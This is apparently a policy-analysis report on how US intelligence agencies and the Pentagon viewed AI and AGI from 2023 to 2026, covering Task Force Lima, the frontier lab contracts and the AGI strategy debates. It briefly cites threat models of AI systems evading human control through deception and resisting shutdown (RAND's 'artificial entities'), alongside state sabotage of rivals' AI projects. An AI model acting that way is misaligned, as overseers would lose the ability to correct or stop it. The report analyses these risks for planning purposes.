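| Capability | Fails. No level of AI ability described. | Fails. Names specific abilities, such as writing computer viruses, but nothing close to general ability. |
| Date | Fails. | Fails. "The next several years" refers to how governments will use generative AI. |
| Break | Partial credit for breakthroughs that specialists cannot foresee. | Partial credit for AI that helps to discover other technologies. |
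| Commitment | Hardly applies. | Hardly applies. |
| Control | Fails. | Fails. |

The commitment test is a poor fit for these documents because threat assessments do not assign American money or posts. The closest equivalent to a commitment would be a report that a foreign government was spending on the assumption that AGI was near. The $13.7 billion from the Chinese state company doesn't qualify because it also covers semiconductors, biotechnology and new materials.

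The 2024 edition has the more interesting idea about a break in the trend. It suggests that by speeding up research, AI could change the pace of progress in many fields at once. If one of those fields were AI, each generation of models would help build the next, but the agencies did not draw that conclusion. Their example was drug discovery, where faster research produces more drugs rather than better AI.

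The agencies gave long-range dates on other subjects, so neither the one-year focus nor a general reluctance to make predictions explains why they gave none for AGI. In 2023 they wrote that China intended to match or surpass the United States in space by 2045. In 2024 they gave 2049 as Beijing's target for a world-class military and cited a predicted shortage of at least ten million health workers by 2030. Many of these dates come from other governments' plans or published projections, which are easier to report than an original judgment about AI. But by January 2024 leading AI companies were publicly discussing when AGI might arrive, and the agencies could have reported those predictions without endorsing them.

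Both editions fit the category of fast but open-ended progress. The 2023 text contains little about AI, but it predicts unforeseeable breakthroughs rather than gradual improvement, so it does not count as incremental. The 2024 text comes closer to expected transformation because it describes "potentially huge" economic effects, but to qualify it would need a date, a clearer break or a commitment, and it has none of these. Neither text expresses doubt about AGI, so neither counts as rejecting it.

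Loss of control is the hardest omission to explain. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 had already included the ability to evade human control through deception in its definition of potentially dangerous models. The assessment deals with foreign threats and the most capable models were American, which may explain the omission, but a Chinese laboratory could also lose control of a model. The agencies do cover accidents in foreign laboratories, since both editions discuss whether COVID-19 began with one.

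## Generative AI trials in the Pentagon, 2023 and 2024

The Pentagon's 2023 strategy left out language models, but Hicks had already created a temporary team, Task Force Lima, on August 10, 2023, to work out what to do with them. Lima collected a long list of jobs that people in the department wanted AI to do, and the list is more specific than anything in the strategies.

### Task Force Lima

In her founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks told Task Force Lima to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the department. The team was also to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research efforts, educate staff, work with companies, universities and allies, and consider the technology's effects on everything from training to facilities. Hicks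 wrote that generative AI "has the potential to be transformative", but didn't specify what it might transform.

Captain M. Xavier Lugo, a Navy logistics officer, ran Lima with a core team of about 15 people and roughly 500 contacts elsewhere in the department, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. Lima could recommend policy but not issue it. Hicks gave the team 18 months. On a March 2024 panel printed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), Lugo said that without a deadline the team would "start studying this problem forever".

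Anyone from a junior enlisted soldier to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, could submit an idea to Task Force Lima through an online portal. The task force had more than 160 ideas early on, mostly for administrative work such as summarizing information, according to Digital Watch's *Pentagon's new initiative Task Force Lima explores the military potential*. By March 2024 it had close to 230.

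Lugo estimated that in roughly 60% of the requests, "all [DOD personnel] are asking for is a chatbot", according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024). One project would have let staff ask questions about the military's huge collection of personnel policies. Another would have summarized their email. Lugo liked that idea until he realized a summary might omit a message ordering someone to a meeting with the boss.

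Lima first sorted the requests by the capability each needed, such as summarization. It then planned to set a minimum standard for each use and check which models met it. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which may be good enough for one kind of road and not for another. In *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage*, William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, added that the exercise should show where models had to improve before a given office could use them. By the end of 2024 the CDAO had grouped the uses into two areas, warfighting (including command and control and decision support) and management (including finance, personnel and health records), according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*.

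### Guidance and the problem of false outputs

Lima drafted interim guidance for the department within 30 days. Few people saw the text because of its classification level, but Lugo later described its two main points. The first was that all existing rules still applied, including those on what information staff could paste into an outside website. The second was that a human was always accountable, so an officer who passed on a chatbot's mistake couldn't blame Google or OpenAI. Staff could experiment within those limits.

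The armed services could set stricter rules. The Navy issued its own guardrails in September 2023, and soon afterward the Space Force temporarily barred its members from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT, citing data security. Lugo knew about the Space Force memo in advance and told DefenseScoop that he'd had no reason to change it.

Martell worried more about accuracy. In August 2023 he told DEF CON, a hacker conference, that the military should not use language models without effective ways to validate them, according to The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. His example was a soldier in the field asking how to set up new equipment. A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, might lead the soldier to connect the wrong parts and blow something up. OODA Loop quotes Martell as saying, "I need five nines of correctness,"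 which means 99.999% accuracy, or at most one wrong answer in 100,000.

No language model in 2023 came close to that standard on open-ended questions, and few human instructors would meet it. The standard suits a soldier wiring up equipment much better than a chaplain drafting a sermon, another of Lima's use cases. Lima's plan to set a separate standard for each use was therefore more practical than a single threshold. The team began with what Lugo called "low-risk mission areas".

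Martell also argued that people often turn to a language model for help with subjects they don't know well, so they have to work hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one. This weakens the interim guidance, because holding people accountable for errors doesn't help them notice those errors. Martell raised the problem again on March 22, 2024, when he told the House Armed Services Committee that ensuring the accuracy and value of language models would be the "biggest charge" for his successor, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon's outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

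### What the trials found

That same month the CDAO tried generative AI in the ninth of its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which it ran every 90 days with the combatant commands. Staff had very little time to recommend how to move supplies from one location to another. Some of them had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and the others worked without it. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the series, described this at CSIS as a single-blind test. Presumably the people judging the plans didn't know who had used the tool, since the participants would have known whether they had it.

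When the moderator asked how much the AI had helped, Strohmeyer said it was proving valuable for some uses and was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box, but he gave no scores or times. He said it was good at searching large amounts of public information for changes, such as new roads, and at writing first drafts of reports for commanders, which staff would then check and edit. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CDAO Officials Update Lima, GIDE, Alpha 1 Efforts* says he told the audience that the models could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours". In the transcript, he says commands already spend those hours on such reports, but he doesn't say how many of them AI would save.

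Security requirements made the newest models hard to get. Lugo called the open internet the wild, the department the zoo, and the isolated systems inside it the cages. The best models were on the open internet. A copy that a company installed on an isolated system would be safe, but it would soon fall behind the public version.

Lugo said everybody had at first been thinking of separate language models for separate organizations. Six months later, by March 2024, his team had concluded that only a handful of companies could build the underlying models, which he said cost about half a billion dollars each, and that the CDAO had no reason to compete with them. The Pentagon's access to frontier models therefore depended on whether the labs wanted military customers.

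### The suppliers move toward defense work

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policies, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first reported. The revised policies still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons or to injure people. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date but describes the update only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

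In a fuller explanation to Verdict, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed its existing work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. That is plausible, although OpenAI could have written an exception for cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work didn't involve weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat such support as separate from work on weapons.

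By October, OpenAI was seeking military customers, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). On October 24 the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, and OpenAI (2024) published a statement the same day on the defense and security work it might do. Its examples were scientific research, logistics, translation and summarization, and reducing civilian harm. The company promised to review each partnership and repeated that its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

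Three more announcements followed within about a month:

- In early November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and intelligence work. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 partners, from Lockheed Martin to Microsoft, and uses that include logistics, cybersecurity and tracking terrorists' finances. One partner, Scale AI, had adapted Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which could help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's weaknesses.
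- On November 7, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defense agencies through Amazon Web Services. The companies' list of tasks, which Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) quotes, begins with "processing vast amounts of complex data rapidly". The hosting environment could hold information up to the secret level, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.
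- On December 4, OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership on defenses against drones. The release, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), promised to improve the ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

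The Anduril agreement was much closer to combat than anything OpenAI had listed in October. It also fit awkwardly with the rule against destroying property, since responding to an attacking drone often means shooting it down. OpenAI might have answered that the system would protect people and that its models would only help operators understand incoming threats.

Anthropic and Meta reached the government mostly through contractors that already had the necessary clearances and contracts. Palantir deployed Claude on classified networks, as Anthropic later confirmed when it announced one of the much larger direct awards of 2025.

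### From Lima to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On December 11, 2024, Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, closed Task Force Lima about two months before the end of its 18-month term. According to AFCEA, she told reporters that the team had submitted a detailed report, but she released only the executive summary.

The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists hallucinations, security weaknesses and poor testing methods among the limits of generative AI. It gives at least as much space to the department's own shortcomings. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power, and purchasing rules written for hardware caused delays. Lima recommended running more pilots, licensing frontier models, and giving suppliers an estimate of how much classified computing the department would need. It also recommended expanding NIPRGPT and a similar tool called CamoGPT, so that staff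 would have less reason to put sensitive information into public chatbots. The Space Force had responded to the same risk in 2023 by telling its staff to stop using such chatbots.

Plumb created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out these recommendations. The CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The cell was to work on 15 uses, from command and control to software development, according to the 315th Airlift Wing. Four would get pilots with frontier models, two in warfighting and two in management.

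The cell had about $100 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025 funding. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CDAO Sunsets Task Force Lima, Launches AI RCC* divides this into $40 million for solutions from new and emerging companies, $35 million for the frontier pilots, $20 million for computing and a development sandbox, and $5 million for quick experiments with users. Lugo estimated that the full sum would have paid for about a fifth of one frontier model. The budget was for testing AI developed by others and included no deployment date.

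### What officials expected of the models

Most of the uses Lima collected were for drafting, search, summarization and coding, and some were planning aids. They are weak evidence of what senior officials expected, because Lugo's team asked staff what they wanted. He called this "a pull approach" in GovCIO's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*, and acknowledged at CSIS that the ideas depended on the imagination and knowledge of the people who submitted them. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT would naturally ask for a more reliable version of it, and few officers would have proposed a system that could replace their whole office.

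Lugo expected the tools to improve, and he said the department should learn to use them with the improvements it needed, as well as in their current form. He also claimed that the department was only a week or two behind the state of the technology, because companies kept telling his team what was coming. Such notice would have helped the Pentagon avoid another surprise like ChatGPT. But vendors are a better source on their next products than on the state of AI in ten years.

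Streilein asked potential suppliers whether they saw AI as the most important invention since the printing press or as hype, with recent advances that were "only incremental" and far from human intelligence. His slides don't include his own answer, and the data services and testing tools he went on to describe would have been useful either way.

The early work on chatbots and email is consistent with an expectation of incremental progress. By December 2024 the CDAO was closer to expecting fast but open-ended progress, describing capabilities as "changing rapidly" and quoting the White House memorandum on a "paradigm shift within the AI field". The summary doesn't mention a future level of ability or a date. It lists errors and security flaws as risks, but doesn't mention systems that resist their operators. Its most forward-looking part is a request for more classified computing, but the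 stated reason was to let more people use generative AI. Lima's unreleased full report may have included a forecast.

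## The argument over whether defense planning should assume AGI

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in its annual report to Congress. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress and has no authority over the Pentagon. By contrast, the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which Radha Plumb closed about three weeks later, wanted more pilots and more classified computing.

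The commission defined AGI as a system that would be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Its proposed project would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, and the Pentagon would help make it a national priority, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The commission gave no specific investment plan. Commission member Jacob Helberg defended the idea by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

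Some key officials in the Biden administration believed that AGI or a self-improving system "could be just over the technical horizon", according to the journalist Graham Webster, who interviewed people who had served in the administration about its limits on chip sales to China. These officials feared that China might get there first. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, quotes Webster's finding. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 threat assessment contains such a judgment, so both left out something that people in the same government believed. However, these are recollections from 2025, and they don't show that the belief was common in the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

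### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, made a more cautious case in February 2025. They wanted the government to plan for AGI, whether or not it raced to build it. The next month Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate Armed Services subcommittee to imagine a lab announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. He then described five problems that AGI could create:

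1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes countries powerful. It could favor forces that hide over forces that search, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as a computer virus.
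4. Artificial entities. AGI might act with enough independence to count as a player in world affairs. In the extreme case it would resist being turned off.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might itself cause a war, because governments would act on what they believed a rival was about to achieve, and they could be wrong.

Mitre argued that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be too serious not to plan for. He gave no date or probability for its arrival. He suggested using the five problems to judge the next National Defense Strategy.

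Mitre told a later briefing that progress on one of the problems could make another worse, according to the summary in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For instance, racing to build a wonder weapon before China does would increase the instability in the fifth problem. A planner who took the list seriously would therefore have trouble endorsing the commission's program.

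### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected the commission's program outright in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), although they expected even more from AI than the commission did. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama. They were writing about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that satellites could easily spot a giant government compound for building it, and that China would not wait to see whether the project worked.

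"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper considers a state that tries to get far ahead by handing AI research over to AI. Ten thousand copies of an AI as capable as a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, might speed up progress tenfold and fit a decade of development into one year. Rival states would then fear that the leading state could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else.

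The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They would start by spying on it, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its data centers or power supply with cyberweapons. If that failed, they could bomb the data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leading state couldn't reliably stop them. A data center above ground has no defense against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that understood this would hold back, much as nuclear powers hold back from a first strike.

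Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists but governments have to maintain it. They recommend spelling out the steps of escalation in advance, keeping large data centers away from cities, and letting rivals inspect AI projects so nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

The inspections are a weak point. Unlike a nuclear launch, a dangerous training run looks much like any other from outside. The same paper dismisses a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it. It argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, which a voluntary pause would not. That may be true, but the threat would have to work before the inspections existed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper fairly sympathetic to deterrence, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and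 other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, and that would be dangerously unstable.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to track rival AI projects, prepare cyberattacks on them, and protect American data centers. Funding preparations to disable a rival's training runs would be better evidence that officials expected transformative AI than buying more chatbots.

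### The case for putting adoption first

The opposing view draws on the history of earlier technologies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that inventing a general-purpose technology often matters less for a country than spreading it through the economy. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* summarizes his finding that what counts is how well companies and governments use an invention, whether it came from home or abroad.

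Ding's claim is about productivity, but a similar one holds for armed forces. Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology has mattered more in military history than achieving the breakthrough first, and cited Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A military that gets the same model six months after a rival may well be using it effectively before the rival has finished its security reviews, if it already has secure networks, trained staff and officers willing to change their plans. As the leading military power, the United States has a particular handicap. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), leading militaries struggle with innovations that disrupt their organization, because it's hard to argue for change in a force that believes it is already ahead.

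Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have the most developed theory of why AI's transformative effects will take so long to arrive. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes new AI methods, the products built on them, people's early use of those products, and the slow changes organizations make to get the full benefit. Each stage can only move so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, computers and the internet.

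In their May 2025 essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans. An atomic explosion is unmistakable and has an immediate effect, but people would argue over whether a given system was AGI, and its effects would depend on years of further work. They also distinguished capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do, and argued that people can keep very capable AI under control by limiting its authority. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that argument and the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a pressure to give AI more authority. An army that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, so each small transfer of authority looks sensible at the time.

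In August 2025 Schmidt seemed to join the critics of the AGI race. He and the researcher Selina Xu argued in a New York Times essay, excerpted at length in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was causing it to neglect "the technology that already exists". Chinese companies were putting AI into hospitals, cars and home appliances, while American tech giants racing to reach AGI first were building data centers that can cost more than $100 billion. Schmidt and Xu cited a survey in which over three-quarters of 475 AI researchers thought current approaches were unlikely to produce a breakthrough to AGI. The survey recorded opinions from before the much stronger models of 2026, so it is weak evidence about them. The argument about neglect doesn't depend on the survey, because even if AGI is coming soon, an organization that can't use today's models will probably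 make poor use of AGI too.

### How quickly capability becomes military power

Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside as a special case, so their theory is harder to apply to defense than its critics and admirers often assume. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that military AI is a very different case. He points out that a hospital adopts AI slowly because its mistakes lead to lawsuits and lost patients. A military gains from even a small edge over an enemy, passes the cost of failed projects to taxpayers, and can keep its errors secret. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treated adoption as a race.

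Sullivan has good evidence that militaries are adopting AI much faster than the decades it took to adopt electricity. With AI tools, Israel's military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude when they began operations against Iran in February 2026, less than 16 months after Anthropic and Palantir first offered it to defense agencies.

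But these examples show fast use, which isn't the same as greater military power. Sullivan acknowledges that nobody outside Israel's military can tell how many of the 100 daily targets were correct. Producing target lists faster is no advantage if the lists are wrong. The secrecy that speeds adoption also hides failures that would otherwise lead a military to change course. The other evidence is also mixed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, defense analyst Paul Scharre calls the US-China contest an "adoption competition" but notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Armed forces can quickly give a million people access to a chatbot, but they can't replace their ships, doctrine and command structure as fast.

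Cyberwarfare is the main exception to slow adoption. A cyberweapon is software, so an attacker doesn't need a factory or a new generation of officers. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in this area. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this for misuse in general. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". RAND's first and third problems therefore largely remain, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption everywhere else. A defense planner could reasonably expect AI to change hacking within months and armored warfare over many years.

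### Whether a short lead could be decisive

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. They thought even that lead would not last, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI and no government could stop all of them from sharing that knowledge. A year later they wrote that the most advanced models were only a few months ahead of models anyone could get. Lawfare also argues that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them.

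The record of 2025 and 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast rivals catch up. It is weaker evidence about the case that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors, in which AI takes over AI research. If that sped up progress tenfold, a six-month lead would come to equal five years of progress at the old pace. The gap would stay that large until the speedup ended, even if the rival followed the same path six months later. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress could accelerate so much, since AI research also needs computing power, money and real-world data. But they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for self-improving AI, a concession that matters for defense planning.

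Five years of extra progress would still have to produce a weapon that worked against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of weapon. The first would let a state dominate others while nuclear deterrence survived, and the second would end deterrence, for example by locating every missile submarine. Locating the submarines would require sensors in the oceans as well as software, and rivals would have time to notice the system being built. Without a weapon that ended deterrence, a country with a short lead might still win a cyber conflict or a regional war, but it would have trouble gaining lasting control over nuclear-armed rivals.

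### What planning costs

Whether defense planning should assume AGI depends on what the planning would involve. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP. A government AGI program with the same share today would cost roughly $120 billion a year, or about a ninth of the fiscal 2027 request in the main defense spending bill. Companies already spend similar amounts on AI, so much of the government's money might only replace theirs. China could also take the program as a bid for dominance and respond.

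Preparing for AGI costs far less than racing to build it. Mitre suggested that officials learn what current AI can do, let military operators experiment with it, and write plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The first two would help with AI adoption whether or not AGI arrives. RAND has also run crisis exercises, which require little beyond some officials' time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these exercises, in which participants face an emergency on the way to AGI and work out a response with someone playing the National Security Advisor.

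Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that planning for AGI makes sense whether one is bullish or bearish about AI. They draw a comparison with the September 11 attacks and the Arab uprisings, when officials could see the underlying trends but had not planned for the worst results. By January 2026, members of Congress were discussing "no-regrets" preparations, or steps worth taking even if AGI never came, at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Congress had just ordered the Pentagon to set up a planning committee, a relatively inexpensive step.

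Schmidt and Xu's worry about distraction applies most strongly to expensive planning. It also applies somewhat to cheap planning, because the people best able to plan for AGI are often also trying to get current AI onto military networks. Still, assigning a few dozen planners is worthwhile if there is even a modest chance of AGI within the period that the Pentagon's budget projections cover.

### Who has changed position

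Schmidt's public position changed the most. Earlier in 2025 he had written in the Wall Street Journal that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. By August he and Xu called the timing uncertain and said science had "yet to find a clear path" to AI that surpasses people. Farrell took this as a sign that the case for betting American strategy on AGI was collapsing. Schmidt had retreated more on timing than on policy, since *Superintelligence Strategy* had already opposed a crash program and called successful adoption of AI a determining factor in national strength.

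Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis but put more weight on what governments should do about misuse. In their 2026 essay, they warn that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly protected. They want to strengthen those defenses instead of restricting who can have powerful models, which they think would gain a few months at most.

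RAND's researchers have moved in a similar direction while continuing to take AGI seriously. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AGI takes. They say explicitly that this isn't a plan for winning the race. Predd, who helped write the original five problems, now stresses arrangements that would keep rival powers stable and leave people with meaningful control (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*). By mid-2026 he and the Princeton skeptics still disagreed about whether AGI was useful to plan around, but both emphasized resilience as an early priority.

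## The frontier lab contracts of 2025

On June 16, 2025, six months after closing Task Force Lima, the CDAO hired OpenAI to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities". On July 14 it made matching awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) counted the four as an $800 million investment, but the CDAO legally committed only about $8 million, or 1% of that total, when it made the awards.

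### Ceilings and spending

The official notices give few details about the work. The War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same wording for all three companies (xAI appears as AIQ Phase LLC). Each would address "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in "enterprise domains", meaning the department's office and business side, and finish around July 2026. OpenAI's notice was just as brief, and DefenseScoop noted that it did not specify what the capabilities would be or which missions they would serve.

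All four awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements. These are binding contracts under a law that exempts them from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, according to Washington Headquarters Services documents for an unrelated project. The Pentagon and the company negotiate the terms, and the company builds a prototype for the department to try. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the same law lets the Pentagon sign a production contract without another competition. The chance of a production contract may be worth more to a lab than the prototype money.

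The CDAO could add work up to a ceiling of $200 million for each lab, but it could also stop at the $1,999,998 it had obligated, or legally committed to pay, to each at the start. After nine months, OpenAI's total obligations were still about $2 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an award record last updated at the end of March 2026. Officials had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the award's listed value by one dollar.

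The public records for the other labs are older. In August 2025, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* showed $2 million obligated to Anthropic, and a separate record showed the same amount for xAI. These records exclude what the department pays for AI through other contracts, such as those with cloud companies or Palantir.

A small initial obligation isn't unusual. The July 14 notice also includes a base maintenance contract worth up to $464 million, with $15,000 obligated at the start. But the Army committed almost $10 million that day to renovating buildings, more than the CDAO had committed to all four labs. Perhaps a fairer comparison is the $35 million the CDAO had set aside in December 2024 for pilots with frontier models, over four times what it obligated in these awards.

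### From chatbots to agents

In its announcement of the July awards, the CDAO (2025) said the labs would help the department "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as search, databases or other software. Asked about a late shipment, a chatbot might draft an email, while an agent might find the order, check the supplier's schedule, compare alternatives and fill in a request for an officer to approve. In an agentic workflow, agents take over several steps of a process from people.

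Most of Lima's requests had been for chatbots, which produce text and leave a person to decide how to use it. The 2025 wording describes AI that does more of the work itself, which makes errors harder to catch. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Under Lima's guidance, a human was accountable for every output, but that is less of a safeguard when the human sees only the last step.

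The tasks planned for AI changed much less. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI wrote about transforming the Pentagon's "administrative operations". OpenAI's other examples included analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) described agents spread "across enterprise systems". Doug Matty, then the head of the CDAO, mentioned warfighting and intelligence as well as business systems, but the CDAO had already listed command and control as a use in 2024.

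Anthropic described a somewhat broader role. It said it would build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data and use its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. The second task is the only part of the published plans that involved a lab advising the Pentagon on where AI might be heading.

The CDAO defined frontier AI companies as those leading the development of the most advanced models and working on both the benefits and the risks. Like "cutting-edge", the term "frontier AI" could describe AGI as easily as the models of 2025, so it doesn't show which the CDAO had in mind. The announcements by the CDAO, Anthropic and Google don't mention AGI or specify a future level of ability, and their only dates are for finishing prototypes. The word "risks" might cover loss of control, but the CDAO didn't say which risks it meant.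 On the five tests, the awards fit the category of fast but open-ended progress.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the department was treating commercial use as a reason to move faster, even though nobody had properly assessed the systems for military work. She accepted that some experimental contracts may not need formal testing, but thought these contracts did because the CDAO said they were for critical national security problems. The danger was limited with $2 million prototypes, but her objection became more serious as the department gave millions of staff access to the same companies' models.

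### Models for classified networks

Anthropic had already built a family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and agencies were running them on Amazon's cloud. Google had approval to host secret and top secret data on systems cut off from the internet. Such arrangements matter because every isolated copy of a model needs computing power inside the secure system and its own security review.

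On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced a much wider set of agreements, described in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Eight companies would put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 is for information up to the secret level, and Level 7 is for more sensitive systems. Anthropic was not included because the department had broken with it earlier that year over terms of use.

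The Pentagon said the tools would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use them. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the agreements in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Officials may well have had specific uses in mind that they could not publish.

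Five of the eight companies allowed onto these networks had not received a 2025 award. The Pentagon left out Anthropic even though it had both an award and a head start on classified systems.

### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The first was Google's Gemini for Government, which was approved for sensitive but unclassified information. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reported that Emil Michael promised three million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. The following month, the department made the platform one of its pace-setting projects.

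Staff found out through a pop-up message that included the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Secretary Pete Hegseth also wrote to the workforce, saying "I expect every member of the department to log in" and that AI "should be your teammate".

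The platform was meant to offer a choice of frontier models, but for almost nine months it had models from only one of the four labs. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT, but ChatGPT went live only on August 31, after months of security testing. xAI's Grok joined the same day. Officials had originally planned to add Claude too, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

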